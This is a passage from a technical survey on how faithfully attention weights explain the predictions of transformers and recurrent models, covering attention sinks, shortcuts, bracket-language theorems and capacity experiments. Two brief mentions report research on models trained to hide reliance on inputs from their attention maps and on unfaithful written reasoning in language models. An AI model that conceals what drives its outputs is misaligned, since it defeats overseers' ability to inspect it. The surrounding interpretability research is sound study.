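Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English, used its attention to match German words with English ones, and compared the matches with those made by people. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the largest product gave 25.0%. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 60.4%. These figures are for matching the German word to the English word the model has just read. Matching it to the word the model is about to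 produce raises the best layer's error rates to 47.7% and 41.4%. Early layers tend to attend to the source of the previous English word, so a translation heatmap can be off by one word. Agreement with human matching tests plausibility more than faithfulness, but the results suggest that the raw weights hide real structure.

The length of a product leaves out its direction. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, and their values are 2 and −2, the products each have length 1 but sum to zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that has little effect on later layers. The measure better describes what goes into one head's average, but a complete explanation of the prediction has to follow that average through the rest of the network.

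### Routes through earlier layers

One layer's map shows only what that layer moves, and not what earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. Consider a model with two layers and three tokens, A, B and C, where C is the position that makes the prediction. In both layers, C gives A a weight of 0.02, B a weight of 0.50 and itself 0.48. In layer 1, B gives A a weight of 0.80, and A, as the first token, can attend only to itself. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each layer just adds the weighted average to the vector already there. A then reaches C's final vector in these ways:

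| Route from A to C | Amount of A |
|---|---|
| B attends to A in layer 1, then C attends to B in layer 2 | 0.40 |
| C attends to A in layer 2 | 0.04 |
| C attends to A in layer 1, and the residual connection keeps it | 0.02 |
| C attends to A in layer 1, then to itself in layer 2 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.47 |

The final vector also contains 1.34 of B and 2.19 of C, so A makes up about 12% of it, although A's weight is 2% in both of C's attention maps. Of the 2.19 for C, 1.00 arrives through the residual connection alone, which has no attention weight, so C's own word would still influence the prediction if C never attended to itself.

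Attention rollout, a method for correcting heatmaps, multiplies the layers' maps together in a similar way. A deep model has too many routes to list one by one. With 58 tokens and BERT's 12 layers, about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ routes connect one input token to one final vector. The feed-forward networks also transform what passes along each route, so the real contributions don't add up as they do here.

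*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces such a route in an open language model with 32 layers. The model reads lists of numbers in which the later steps repeat the earlier ones. In one list, 417 is followed by 409, a step of −8, and much later the list reaches 450. The next step should be −8 again, so the next number should be 442. To predict it, the model needs both 417 and 409.

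A linear regression could recover the step of −8 from the vector at 409 from about layer 7 onwards. Chowdhury and colleagues then ran the model on a list in which every number was 100. They copied in the internal vectors from the original run, one position at a time, along with the final position's queries, so that it would attend to the same place as before. When they copied the vectors from the position of 409, the probability of the answer 100 − 8 = 92 rose clearly, starting at around layer 15. Because 417 was not in the new list, it could affect the answer only through what earlier layers had stored at 409, or through the copied queries. A heatmap of the later layers might highlight 409 and leave 417 blank, although the step depends equally on both.

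The model was not very good at this task. Its average error was 4.3, while repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5, since the steps mostly lie between −9 and 9. The copying experiment used 100 lists that the model had continued correctly, so it shows how the model works when it succeeds.

### The pattern of weights as a signal

An input can also influence the output by changing the weights on other inputs. In the question-answering models from the shuffling experiments, the question affected the output only by helping to set the weights on the passage. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) described a more misleading version, which they named a combinatorial shortcut, in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. In their extreme example, the attention layer highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The classifier can then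 predict the correct label from which end is highlighted, whatever the words mean.

Suppose the tokens "A" and "B" appear in every review and have the values 1 and −1. Putting all the weight on "A" gives an output of 1, and putting it all on "B" gives −1. Neither token contains any information about the review, so the output's information about the review comes from the choice between them.

Bai and colleagues deliberately created this situation with the IMDB film reviews. They added four meaningless tokens, "A" to "D", to every review and let the model attend only to these and the review's first five words. The query came from the whole text. The table shows how much attention the meaningless tokens received in the training data, averaged over ten runs. One version of the model summed the weighted vectors, and the other passed them through an additional trainable network.

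| Model after the attention layer | Reviews | "A" | "B", "C" and "D" together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Sum | Negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Further network | Positive | 16.1% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| Further network | Negative | 1.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

The model that summed the vectors gave "A" two-thirds of the weight in positive reviews and almost none in negative ones. Bai and colleagues suggested that the weight went to "A" because, in the fixed word vectors they used, "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three letters are slightly closer to "bad". Words after the fifth could not receive attention weight, but they could still determine the prediction through the query.

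An erasure test might miss this problem. Removing the weight on "A" would probably change many positive predictions, because the output depends on that weight, so the heatmap could pass as faithful. But "A" is in every review, so it can't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

Attention could reach so few of the useful words that a shortcut was hard to avoid, so the experiment proves that shortcuts are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Bai and colleagues trained one network to pick ten words from a film review, and another to reproduce a classifier's prediction from those ten words. When they gave the same ten words to the classifier itself, it repeated its original prediction for 89.2% of reviews. When the selecting network also received the classifier's prediction as an input, the figure fell to 48.8%, and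 the network often selected meaningless words such as "and". It could now encode the prediction in its choice of words, so the words no longer had to be informative. The same change lowered the figure from 88.2% to 77.8% on Yelp reviews, but improved the results on two sets of images.

Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. One is to train everything after the attention layer with random weights, freeze it, and only then train the attention layer, so that the later part never learns to read a code in the weights. This raised the IMDB figure from 48.8% to 97.1%, although on images of handwritten digits it lowered the figure from 94.9% to 66.3%. The other remedy multiplies each training example's loss by

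$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ is the set of attention weights. An example counts for less if its weights already give the label away. This reached 94.3% on IMDB. In the experiment with meaningless tokens, the model with the further network still gave them about a fifth of its attention after this correction, but the share was nearly the same for positive reviews (20.5%) and negative ones (20.8%). The total weight on them therefore revealed almost nothing about the label.

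### Attention sinks

Language models often give much of their attention to the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements from a 15-billion-parameter model where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. The words of that prompt share the rest, so even an important word may look faint in an attention heatmap.

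Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and a later word a weight of 0.05, and their values are 0.1 and 3. Each contributes its weight times its value, so the first token contributes 0.095 and the later word contributes 0.15. The later word has a larger effect even though it gets a nineteenth of the first token's weight.

Barbero and colleagues found a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the input. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker had the shortest. When the head attends to the marker, which serves as an attention sink, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

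#### Why sinks form

One account is that, because softmax weights sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that this can force a sink to appear. In the task he analysed, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other position. At those other positions, weight on ordinary tokens would add their value vectors to the output and make it nonzero. The model could shrink those vectors to zero, but then it couldn't compute the average at the trigger. It therefore has to put the weight on the first token, whose content never changes and whose value vector can be zero.

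Ran-Milo showed that as the worst-case error of a model with one attention layer goes to zero, its weight on the first token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, he proved only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. He also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the first token, using attention weights that need not sum to 1. The models he trained on the task behaved as the theory predicts. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) had earlier found no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights also did not have to sum to 1.

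Barbero and colleagues gave a complementary explanation, that sinks limit mixing. Every layer of attention makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and in a deep model they could become hard to tell apart. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the vectors at other positions if they had also removed the beginning marker. If their explanation is right, larger models should have more sinks, and the Llama 3.1 family fits this pattern. In that family, 46% of heads had a strong sink in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

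GPT-2's attention sink, the heavy attention that later tokens give to the first position, hardly depends on which word is there. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position. It was 0.563 normally and 0.561 after they blanked out the first token's own embedding, but it dropped to 0.017 when they replaced the signal that marks the first position with the one for the second. The sink also depends on a learned constant in GPT-2's queries. Many other models have sinks without this constant, so the mechanism must differ between architectures.

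#### Models without sinks

If a sink works as an off switch, a model with a better off switch shouldn't need sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with gates, which are learned multipliers that can reduce what attention adds. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that give the first token more than a set amount of weight on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

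| Model | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Gate for each channel, computed from the current vector | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate for each channel, the same for every input | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| No gate, trained to predict only tokens with a long context | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Gates that respond to the input nearly eliminated the sinks without raising perplexity, while fixed gates barely reduced them. This is good evidence that sinks switch heads off when they aren't needed for the input. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports no sinks in gated models trained for longer, on 3.5 trillion tokens.

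Sun and colleagues also changed the models' normalisation, which removed most of the extremely large activations that usually accompany sinks. The sinks remained, so they don't depend on those activations.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that sinks limit mixing. Barbero and colleagues trained small models and found almost no sinks with contexts of 128 tokens but many with longer ones. Sun and colleagues later found about the same sink ratio whether the longest context was 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and a much lower ratio when they left out the predictions with short contexts. They concluded that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words. The models differed in size by a factor of nearly 60, and the shortest contexts also differed, so both groups may be right about the range they tested.

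#### Removing a sink

A sink can contribute almost nothing to the output and still be essential, because it keeps the other weights small. In the example with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the output is 0.245. Setting the sink's weight to zero and leaving the other weight unchanged lowers the output to 0.15. If the remaining weight is also rescaled to 1, as the softmax does when a token is removed, the output rises to 3.

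Barbero and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in small language models trained with the marker always in first place. Removing the marker eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as a sink, and adding a marker after training made almost no difference.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many of the heads that attend mainly to a sink seem redundant, and proposes removing these heads while keeping the marker. Diffusion language models, which generally fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, also need somewhere to put spare weight. Their sinks move around and often fall on mask tokens or spaces. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that giving such models a sink token with a stable position improved their performance.

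In a heatmap, a large weight on a sink mainly means that the head has little effect at the attending position. Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights would make such a head look as active as one with a large effect. Multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed vector avoids this, because the products are all small when the head has little effect.

Some sinks may hold information, however. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and that this affects what the model generates. A beginning marker in a left-to-right model can't gather information from later tokens, since it can attend only to itself. But sinks also form on separators, punctuation and image patches, which can take in information from other positions. Whether a particular sink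 is inert depends on its value vector.

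## Does extra capacity make attention less faithful?

Extra capacity can make attention less faithful, though the number of parameters seems to matter less than where they are and whether they mix information between positions. The hypothesis is that added trainable parameters give a network other ways to solve a task, so training need not make it rely on the inputs it attends to. In the best-known studies, Jain and Wallace (2019) and Serrano and Smith (2019) each found that attention was a better guide to which inputs mattered in models with simpler encoders. But simpler encoders have fewer parameters and also mix less information between positions, so these comparisons can't show which difference was responsible.

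### Simpler encoders

Jain and Wallace repeated their gradient comparison with an encoder that passes each word's vector through one small trainable layer without combining it with neighbouring words' vectors. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between attention and gradients for some of their datasets.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder (BiLSTM) | Each word processed separately |
|---|---|---|
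| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Attention correlated more strongly with gradients in the simpler encoder than in the BiLSTM on every dataset tested. On bAbI 2, attention and gradients put 92% of word pairs in the same order with the simpler encoder and 58.5% with the BiLSTM.

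Part of this improvement follows from the arithmetic. These gradients hold the attention weights fixed, so if the vector $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, the size of that word's gradient is

$$g_t \;\propto\; \alpha_t \left| \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \right|$$

A word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so weights and gradients would tend to correlate even if the weights were random. In a BiLSTM, word $t$ also affects the vectors at other positions, so its gradient also depends on their weights. The high correlations in the simpler model therefore show that a weight scales the influence of its own word, which is part of what a reader wants from a heatmap, but not that the model learned to attend to better words.

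Leave-one-out effects depend less directly on the attention weights, because the model recomputes its attention after each deletion. Their correlation with attention was also higher for the simpler encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison. Jain and Wallace reported that the simpler encoders did about as well on classification but markedly worse on question answering. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar model, which processes each word separately, answered 42.0% of the bAbI 1 questions correctly, compared with 99.1% for a recurrent model, and 33.2% of the bAbI 2 questions, compared with 40.1%. So the largest gain in correlation, on bAbI 2, came on a kind of task that the simpler model does badly. Attention can be faithful to a poor model, but this comparison doesn't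 show how the same encoder would affect faithfulness in a model that has solved the task.

Serrano and Smith tested models that attend directly over words by erasing text in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to erase a very large share of the text. They had to erase much less with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only nearby words, and even less with no encoder. The table shows the accuracy of these models, in per cent.

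| Dataset | Classes | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB | 10 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 5 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

On Yahoo, removing the encoder lowered the score by only 3.2 points, so most of the recurrent model's performance on this task evidently doesn't depend on mixing information across words. Yet that mixing made the model's decisions much harder to trace to a few words.

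If a model's decision changes after fewer words are erased, that does not by itself mean its attention ranking is better. In models without an encoder, erasing words in random order also mostly changed decisions sooner, which Serrano and Smith took as a sign that the decisions were more brittle. Comparing attention with another ranking in the same model is more informative. Attention generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better in models without an encoder, but usually did worse in models with one. Even without an encoder to mix information between words, ranking words by the product of attention and gradient often found a smaller set that changed the decision, so the attention weights alone left out something important.

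### When the highlighted input counts against the prediction

A heatmap can also mislead by highlighting an input that works against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this as follows:

1. Take the input $x^*$ whose explanation score $w(x^*)$ is largest in absolute size.
2. Remove it and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

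$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

3. Count a violation if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs.

Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention fails whenever removing the most heavily weighted input makes the model more confident. In the three-token example, this violation occurs only if one rescales the other weights after removing the token. Otherwise, the model becomes less confident. Because the result can depend this much on how an input is removed, Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three methods: deleting the input, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

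The table gives the share of examples with a violation. VQA 2.0 consists of questions about images. The gradient is with respect to the attention weight.

| Explanation score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasised that raw attention has no sign. In their example, a review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and attention can only give both phrases positive scores. But multiplying attention by the size of the gradient, which adds no sign, reduced violations slightly more than multiplying it by the gradient's sign alone, and far more on AG News. This suggests that raw attention also often gives high weight to inputs with little effect. The test does not account for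 the size of an effect, so when removing an input barely changes the confidence, whether a violation occurs may be close to chance.

Explanation methods that did well on simple attention models tended to do worse on transformers, where the violation rate for attention multiplied by its gradient was about 14 points higher. To test whether depth was responsible, the researchers varied the number of non-linear layers in four recurrent and convolutional models. For almost every explanation method, violations became more common on both SST and Yelp as the number of layers grew.

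This supports the hypothesis that capacity makes explanations less faithful, but it is weak evidence about attention in particular, because gradient-based methods got worse too. A non-linear layer can make an input support the prediction in one context and oppose it in another, which is hard for any method to express with one score per input. All four models also had encoders that mix information from different words, and more layers may have increased the mixing or changed how the network used the already mixed vectors. If deeper models depend less on any single word, more of the measured effects will be near zero, where violations are partly noise.

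### Balanced brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can solve a simple task perfectly with attention patterns that look nothing like the task's structure. The task uses a Dyck language, which consists of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". In a bounded Dyck language, the depth, or number of brackets still open at any point, can't exceed a fixed limit.

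The model reads part of a string and predicts the next bracket. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", so the prediction depends on the type of the last bracket still open. A programmer would track this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. Attention could work similarly by concentrating on the last unmatched bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do this.

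#### The balance condition

The theorem concerns two-layer transformers and assumes that the first layer is minimal, meaning that its output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. This strong restriction makes the result more striking, because a less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions. The theorem also assumes that a normalising step after the second attention layer rescales that layer's output to a fixed length.

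Suppose the second layer gives an open bracket and its closing partner the attention scores $s_o$ and $s_c$, and their value vectors are $v_o$ and $v_c$. For the model to predict optimally at every length, the pair must cancel:

$$e^{s_o} v_o + e^{s_c} v_c = 0$$

Strictly, this holds after the normalising step has subtracted each vector's mean.

The proof works by inserting the same matched pair into a string repeatedly. A matched pair doesn't affect which bracket may come next, so the correct prediction stays the same. If the pair left even a small remainder in the sum, a million copies would leave a million times as much. After the normalising step rescaled the total to a fixed length, the unmatched brackets would contribute almost nothing to it, and the model could no longer predict which one to close.

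This puts few constraints on the attention scores. The difference $s_o - s_c$ must be the same whichever bracket is attending, so that one choice of value vectors can cancel the pair every time. Wen, Liu and colleagues showed that this condition is also sufficient for a suitable construction to work, if the first layer's vectors are sufficiently distinct and a large feed-forward network follows the attention. Their construction uses six layers, and its width grows with the square of the number of bracket types times the maximum depth.

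In a small example that ignores the mean subtraction, the string is "[()" and the value vectors are (0, 1) for "[", (1, 0) for "(" and (−1, 0) for ")".

| Weight on "[" | Weight on "(" | Weight on ")" | Weighted average | After rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, 0.33) | (0, 1) |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | (0, 0.10) | (0, 1) |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0, 0.80) | (0, 1) |

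The rest of the network receives the same vector each time and can compute from it that a square bracket is open. Only the last heatmap resembles the stack. The middle one shows 90% of the weight on a finished pair that is irrelevant to the answer.

It follows that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck strings of any length with uniform attention in the second layer. Models that Wen, Liu and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy. Training never produces a model that is perfect at every length, so they also proved an approximate version of the result. If a model is nearly optimal on strings of length $N$, what remains after a matched pair cancels is at most a constant divided by $N$, relative to the rest of the attention output. Many different attention patterns are still possible when the pairs cancel only approximately.

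Wen, Liu and colleagues said the uniform solution violates faithfulness because its attention doesn't reflect the task's structure. That use of the word is debatable, since faithfulness concerns what the model's output depends on. In the table's second row, erasing the weight on "(" leaves a large uncancelled contribution from ")". Each bracket of the finished pair therefore matters a great deal to this model, even though together they contribute nothing. The theorem is better evidence against the mechanism claim, because the algorithm also depends heavily on the value vectors and the later layers, which one layer's heatmap doesn't show.

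#### What training finds

Wen, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on strings with two types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of four. The models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. To measure how much attention differed between models, the researchers summed the squared differences between two models' second-layer attention weights on the same string, and averaged this over 40 random initialisations.

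| Model | Average difference between heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, without position information | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Random heatmaps, for comparison | 2.85 |

Two equally good models with an ordinary first layer had attention almost as different as two random heatmaps, and using a minimal first layer reduced the difference by about 90%. This is some of the clearest evidence that freedom in earlier layers affects the attention that training produces in later ones. However, the minimal layer removes trainable parameters and passes on only type and depth, so this comparison, too, changed both capacity and mixing. Most of the heatmaps still did not look like stacks, and they varied with the learning rate and the way the first layer represented type and depth.

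The same paper proves a theorem about random transformers that have four times as many layers as any given small transformer, and enough extra width. With high probability, setting some of the large network's parameters to zero makes it closely approximate the small one. One can also turn the same large network into approximations of two different transformers while keeping any one chosen weight matrix identical in both. The theorem concerns stored parameters rather than attention weights, and untrained networks, but it illustrates how little one part of a large network may reveal about the whole.

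Developers can also deliberately train models to exploit this freedom. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports that models can learn to put little attention on inputs they still rely on, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Less mixing with the same parameters

Mohankumar and colleagues came close to changing mixing alone. They trained a recurrent model in the usual way, and then trained it again with a penalty for producing similar vectors at different positions. The penalty uses a measure called conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors:

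$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\left(h_t, \bar{h}\right), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

When conicity is high, the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, and shuffling the attention weights tends to change the prediction little. The penalty adds no parameters to the recurrent encoder, which has about 570,000 for most datasets.

The table compares the ordinary model with the one trained to keep its vectors different. The last column is the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients, so its figures can't be compared with the Kendall's tau values above.

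| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8 → 80.0 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5 → 88.5 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| CNN | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.56 → 0.07 | 99.1 → 100.0 | 0.56 → 0.91 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.48 → 0.05 | 40.1 → 40.2 | 0.16 → 0.70 |

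The correlation rose on 13 of 14 datasets, all except SNLI. On bAbI 2 it more than quadrupled, even though the model had the same number of parameters and its accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the output more, and on several datasets the decision flipped after far fewer erasures. A large number of parameters therefore doesn't by itself make attention a poor explanation of a model's predictions.

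The results also suggest that a model can use context without making its attention misleading. With the penalty, the recurrent model answered every bAbI 1 question correctly, while the model that processes each word separately answered 42% correctly. The penalised model must therefore have combined information across words, yet its attention agreed closely with the gradients.

Conicity, however, is only an indirect measure of mixing. If an encoder moved every word's vector one place to the right, conicity would stay the same, but every heatmap would highlight the wrong words. The better agreement with gradients, which trace influence back to the original words, suggests that the penalty did reduce mixing. Confirming this would require measuring how much each vector depends on other words, as Brunner and colleagues did for BERT. The penalty may also have reduced capacity in another sense,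 by limiting which functions the model could learn in practice.

### More capacity without mixing

The opposite case is a model that never mixes its inputs but has more parameters than it needs. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) introduces a task for studying such models. Each example is a mosaic of nine segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label, and the other eight are background. A scoring network computes an attention score for each segment separately, and a second network classifies the weighted average of the segments. Since only the foreground contains information about the label, one can check how often it has the highest weight.

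In one experiment, the scoring network was linear and the classifier had two layers. The trained model classified every example correctly but gave the foreground the highest weight in only about 70% of them. A linear scoring network could have picked out the foreground every time, but the classifier learned to predict correctly even when the scoring network did not.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose each segment is a single number, every background segment is 5, and the foreground is 14 for one class and −4 for the other. At the start of training, the attention weights are all about one ninth, so the average is

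$$\frac{14 + 8 \times 5}{9} = 6 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{-4 + 8 \times 5}{9} = 4$$

A classifier that can tell 6 from 4 gets every label right. The loss then approaches zero, and so do the gradients that would have trained the scoring network to find the foreground. With more classes and more varied backgrounds, the averages are harder to tell apart. A more powerful classifier is more likely to separate them before the attention has improved, so the capacity hypothesis can apply even without any mixing.

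But Pandey and colleagues found that too little capacity can cause the same problem. In another experiment, both networks were linear, and no linear scoring network could separate the foreground from the background. The model still reached 100% accuracy, but it put the highest weight on the foreground only about 67% of the time. A more powerful scoring network could have represented the right attention. In a third experiment, two linear networks could have achieved both perfect accuracy and perfect attention, but training led to perfect accuracy with attention that was again correct only about 67% of the time.

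Extra processing before the average seemed to help. For mosaics of nine photographs, Pandey and colleagues compared averaging the raw images with averaging the output of the scoring network's sixth layer, which still processes each image separately. The foreground had the highest weight in 79.8% of examples when they averaged raw images and 86.2% when they averaged processed ones, while accuracy stayed at about 95%. In a similar experiment on artificial data, the figure rose from 77.8% to 87.0%. The comparison also changes what the classifier receives, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any added layer makes attention worse.

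These experiments used one trained model for each illustration and only a few random seeds for the mosaics of photographs. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) retrained models up to 100 times and showed that the number of seeds matters. Their models classify sets of 250 items, such as images of digits or measurements of single cells, and process each item separately before attention combines them. In the simplest task, a set is positive if it contains at least one item of the relevant kind.

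They scored attention by the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item has a higher weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On artificial data, the models selected for the simplest task all reached 100% validation accuracy. Yet in one configuration, the attention scores of the best and worst retrainings differed by 0.74. Since no score can exceed 1, the worst model must have scored 0.26 or less, so it usually gave irrelevant items more weight than relevant ones. In another configuration, the difference was only 0.13.

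All retrainings of a configuration had the same number of parameters, and none of the models mixed items before the attention layer, so neither size nor mixing can account for the 0.74 difference. The task probably made such differences more likely, because about half the items in a positive set were relevant and a model could do well without picking out any particular one. If chance alone can move the score this much, comparing one small model with one large model shows very little about the effect of size.

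### Varying one thing at a time

To separate the two explanations, one could train four versions of a model, each with an encoder that processes every word separately, followed by an attention layer and a classifier. Two versions would have a narrow encoder and the other two a wide one. For vectors with 128 entries, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units has about 33,000 weights, and one with 1,024 hidden units has about 262,000. Widening the encoder adds parameters without letting any word affect another word's vector.

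Mixing can be added without adding parameters. In one narrow and one wide version, a fixed rule replaces each vector with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. If capacity alone makes attention less faithful, attention should be less faithful in the wide version than in the narrow one even without mixing. If mixing is the cause, the rule should reduce faithfulness by a similar amount at both widths. If a wide network is better at using mixed vectors, the rule should reduce faithfulness more in the wide version.

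Several details would affect whether the results meant anything:

- The task must need attention, which a uniform baseline can check, but be solvable without context, or the models without mixing will simply fail.
- Erasure should remove the original word and rerun the encoder, instead of removing only the vector at its position.
- The researchers should check how far each vector depends on other words, because a trained network might partly undo the fixed rule.
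- Each version needs dozens of random seeds, and the versions should be compared at similar accuracy.

Another pair of models could have the extra parameters after the attention layer. The mosaic experiments and the bracket theorem both suggest that a powerful network there can make up for uninformative attention, so added capacity may reduce faithfulness most in that position.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides a more suitable task. It trains transformers on sequences of states, each with 16 tokens by default. A sparse matrix determines how the tokens of one state depend on those of the previous state, so the correct attention pattern is known exactly. In a one-layer transformer, the loss dropped suddenly when two attention heads jointly learned one row of the matrix. The experiments vary the sparsity of the pattern and the length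 of the context. Keeping those fixed and varying the encoder's width and mixing would test the capacity hypothesis much more directly than the 2019 comparisons did.

*Lie to Me* (2026) studied a different kind of explanation from attention maps, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Across 12 models, the number of parameters used per token explained only about 7% of the variation in how faithful this reasoning was. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0% for faithfulness, while a model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token scored 84.9%.

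## Can transformers do well without learned attention patterns?

Transformers can classify text and add numbers about as well with fixed attention patterns as with learned ones. But with fixed patterns they predict words much worse, and they mostly fail when they have to look something up in their input. These findings come from experiments that remove a model's ability to choose attention weights for each text and measure what the other parameters can do alone. The experiments help answer a question the encoder comparisons left open, whether spare capacity elsewhere in a network can replace attention.

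Researchers have fixed transformers' attention weights at average, random or learned values, then retrained different amounts of the model. As with the uniform baseline for recurrent classifiers, retraining matters because a trained model may rely on attention weights that it could have learned to do without.

### Average attention

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced the attention weights of trained models with averages:

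1. Run the model on many texts and record every head's attention weights.
2. Average them entry by entry, which gives one constant matrix for each head.
3. Use the constant matrix in place of the head's own weights, whatever the input.
4. Leave the model's parameters alone and train a small classifier on the vectors from its layers.
5. Compare the score with that of a classifier trained in the same way on the unaltered model.

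If $A_i^h$ is the matrix of head $h$ for text $i$, and there are $|D|$ texts, the constant matrix is

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

The researchers tested the base and large versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on six tasks. Replacing every attention matrix with a constant one lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the unaltered models. Replacing only half usually lowered scores only slightly and sometimes raised them. To choose that half, the researchers used training to set how much each head blended its own weights with the constant ones, then replaced the heads that relied least on their own weights.

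The table gives the results for the base version of RoBERTa. The fourth column shows the results when the researchers set every attention weight to zero, which removes the heads. The last column shows the gain over those results from constant attention, divided by the gain from ordinary attention.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Constant attention | No attention | Share of attention's benefit kept |
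|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
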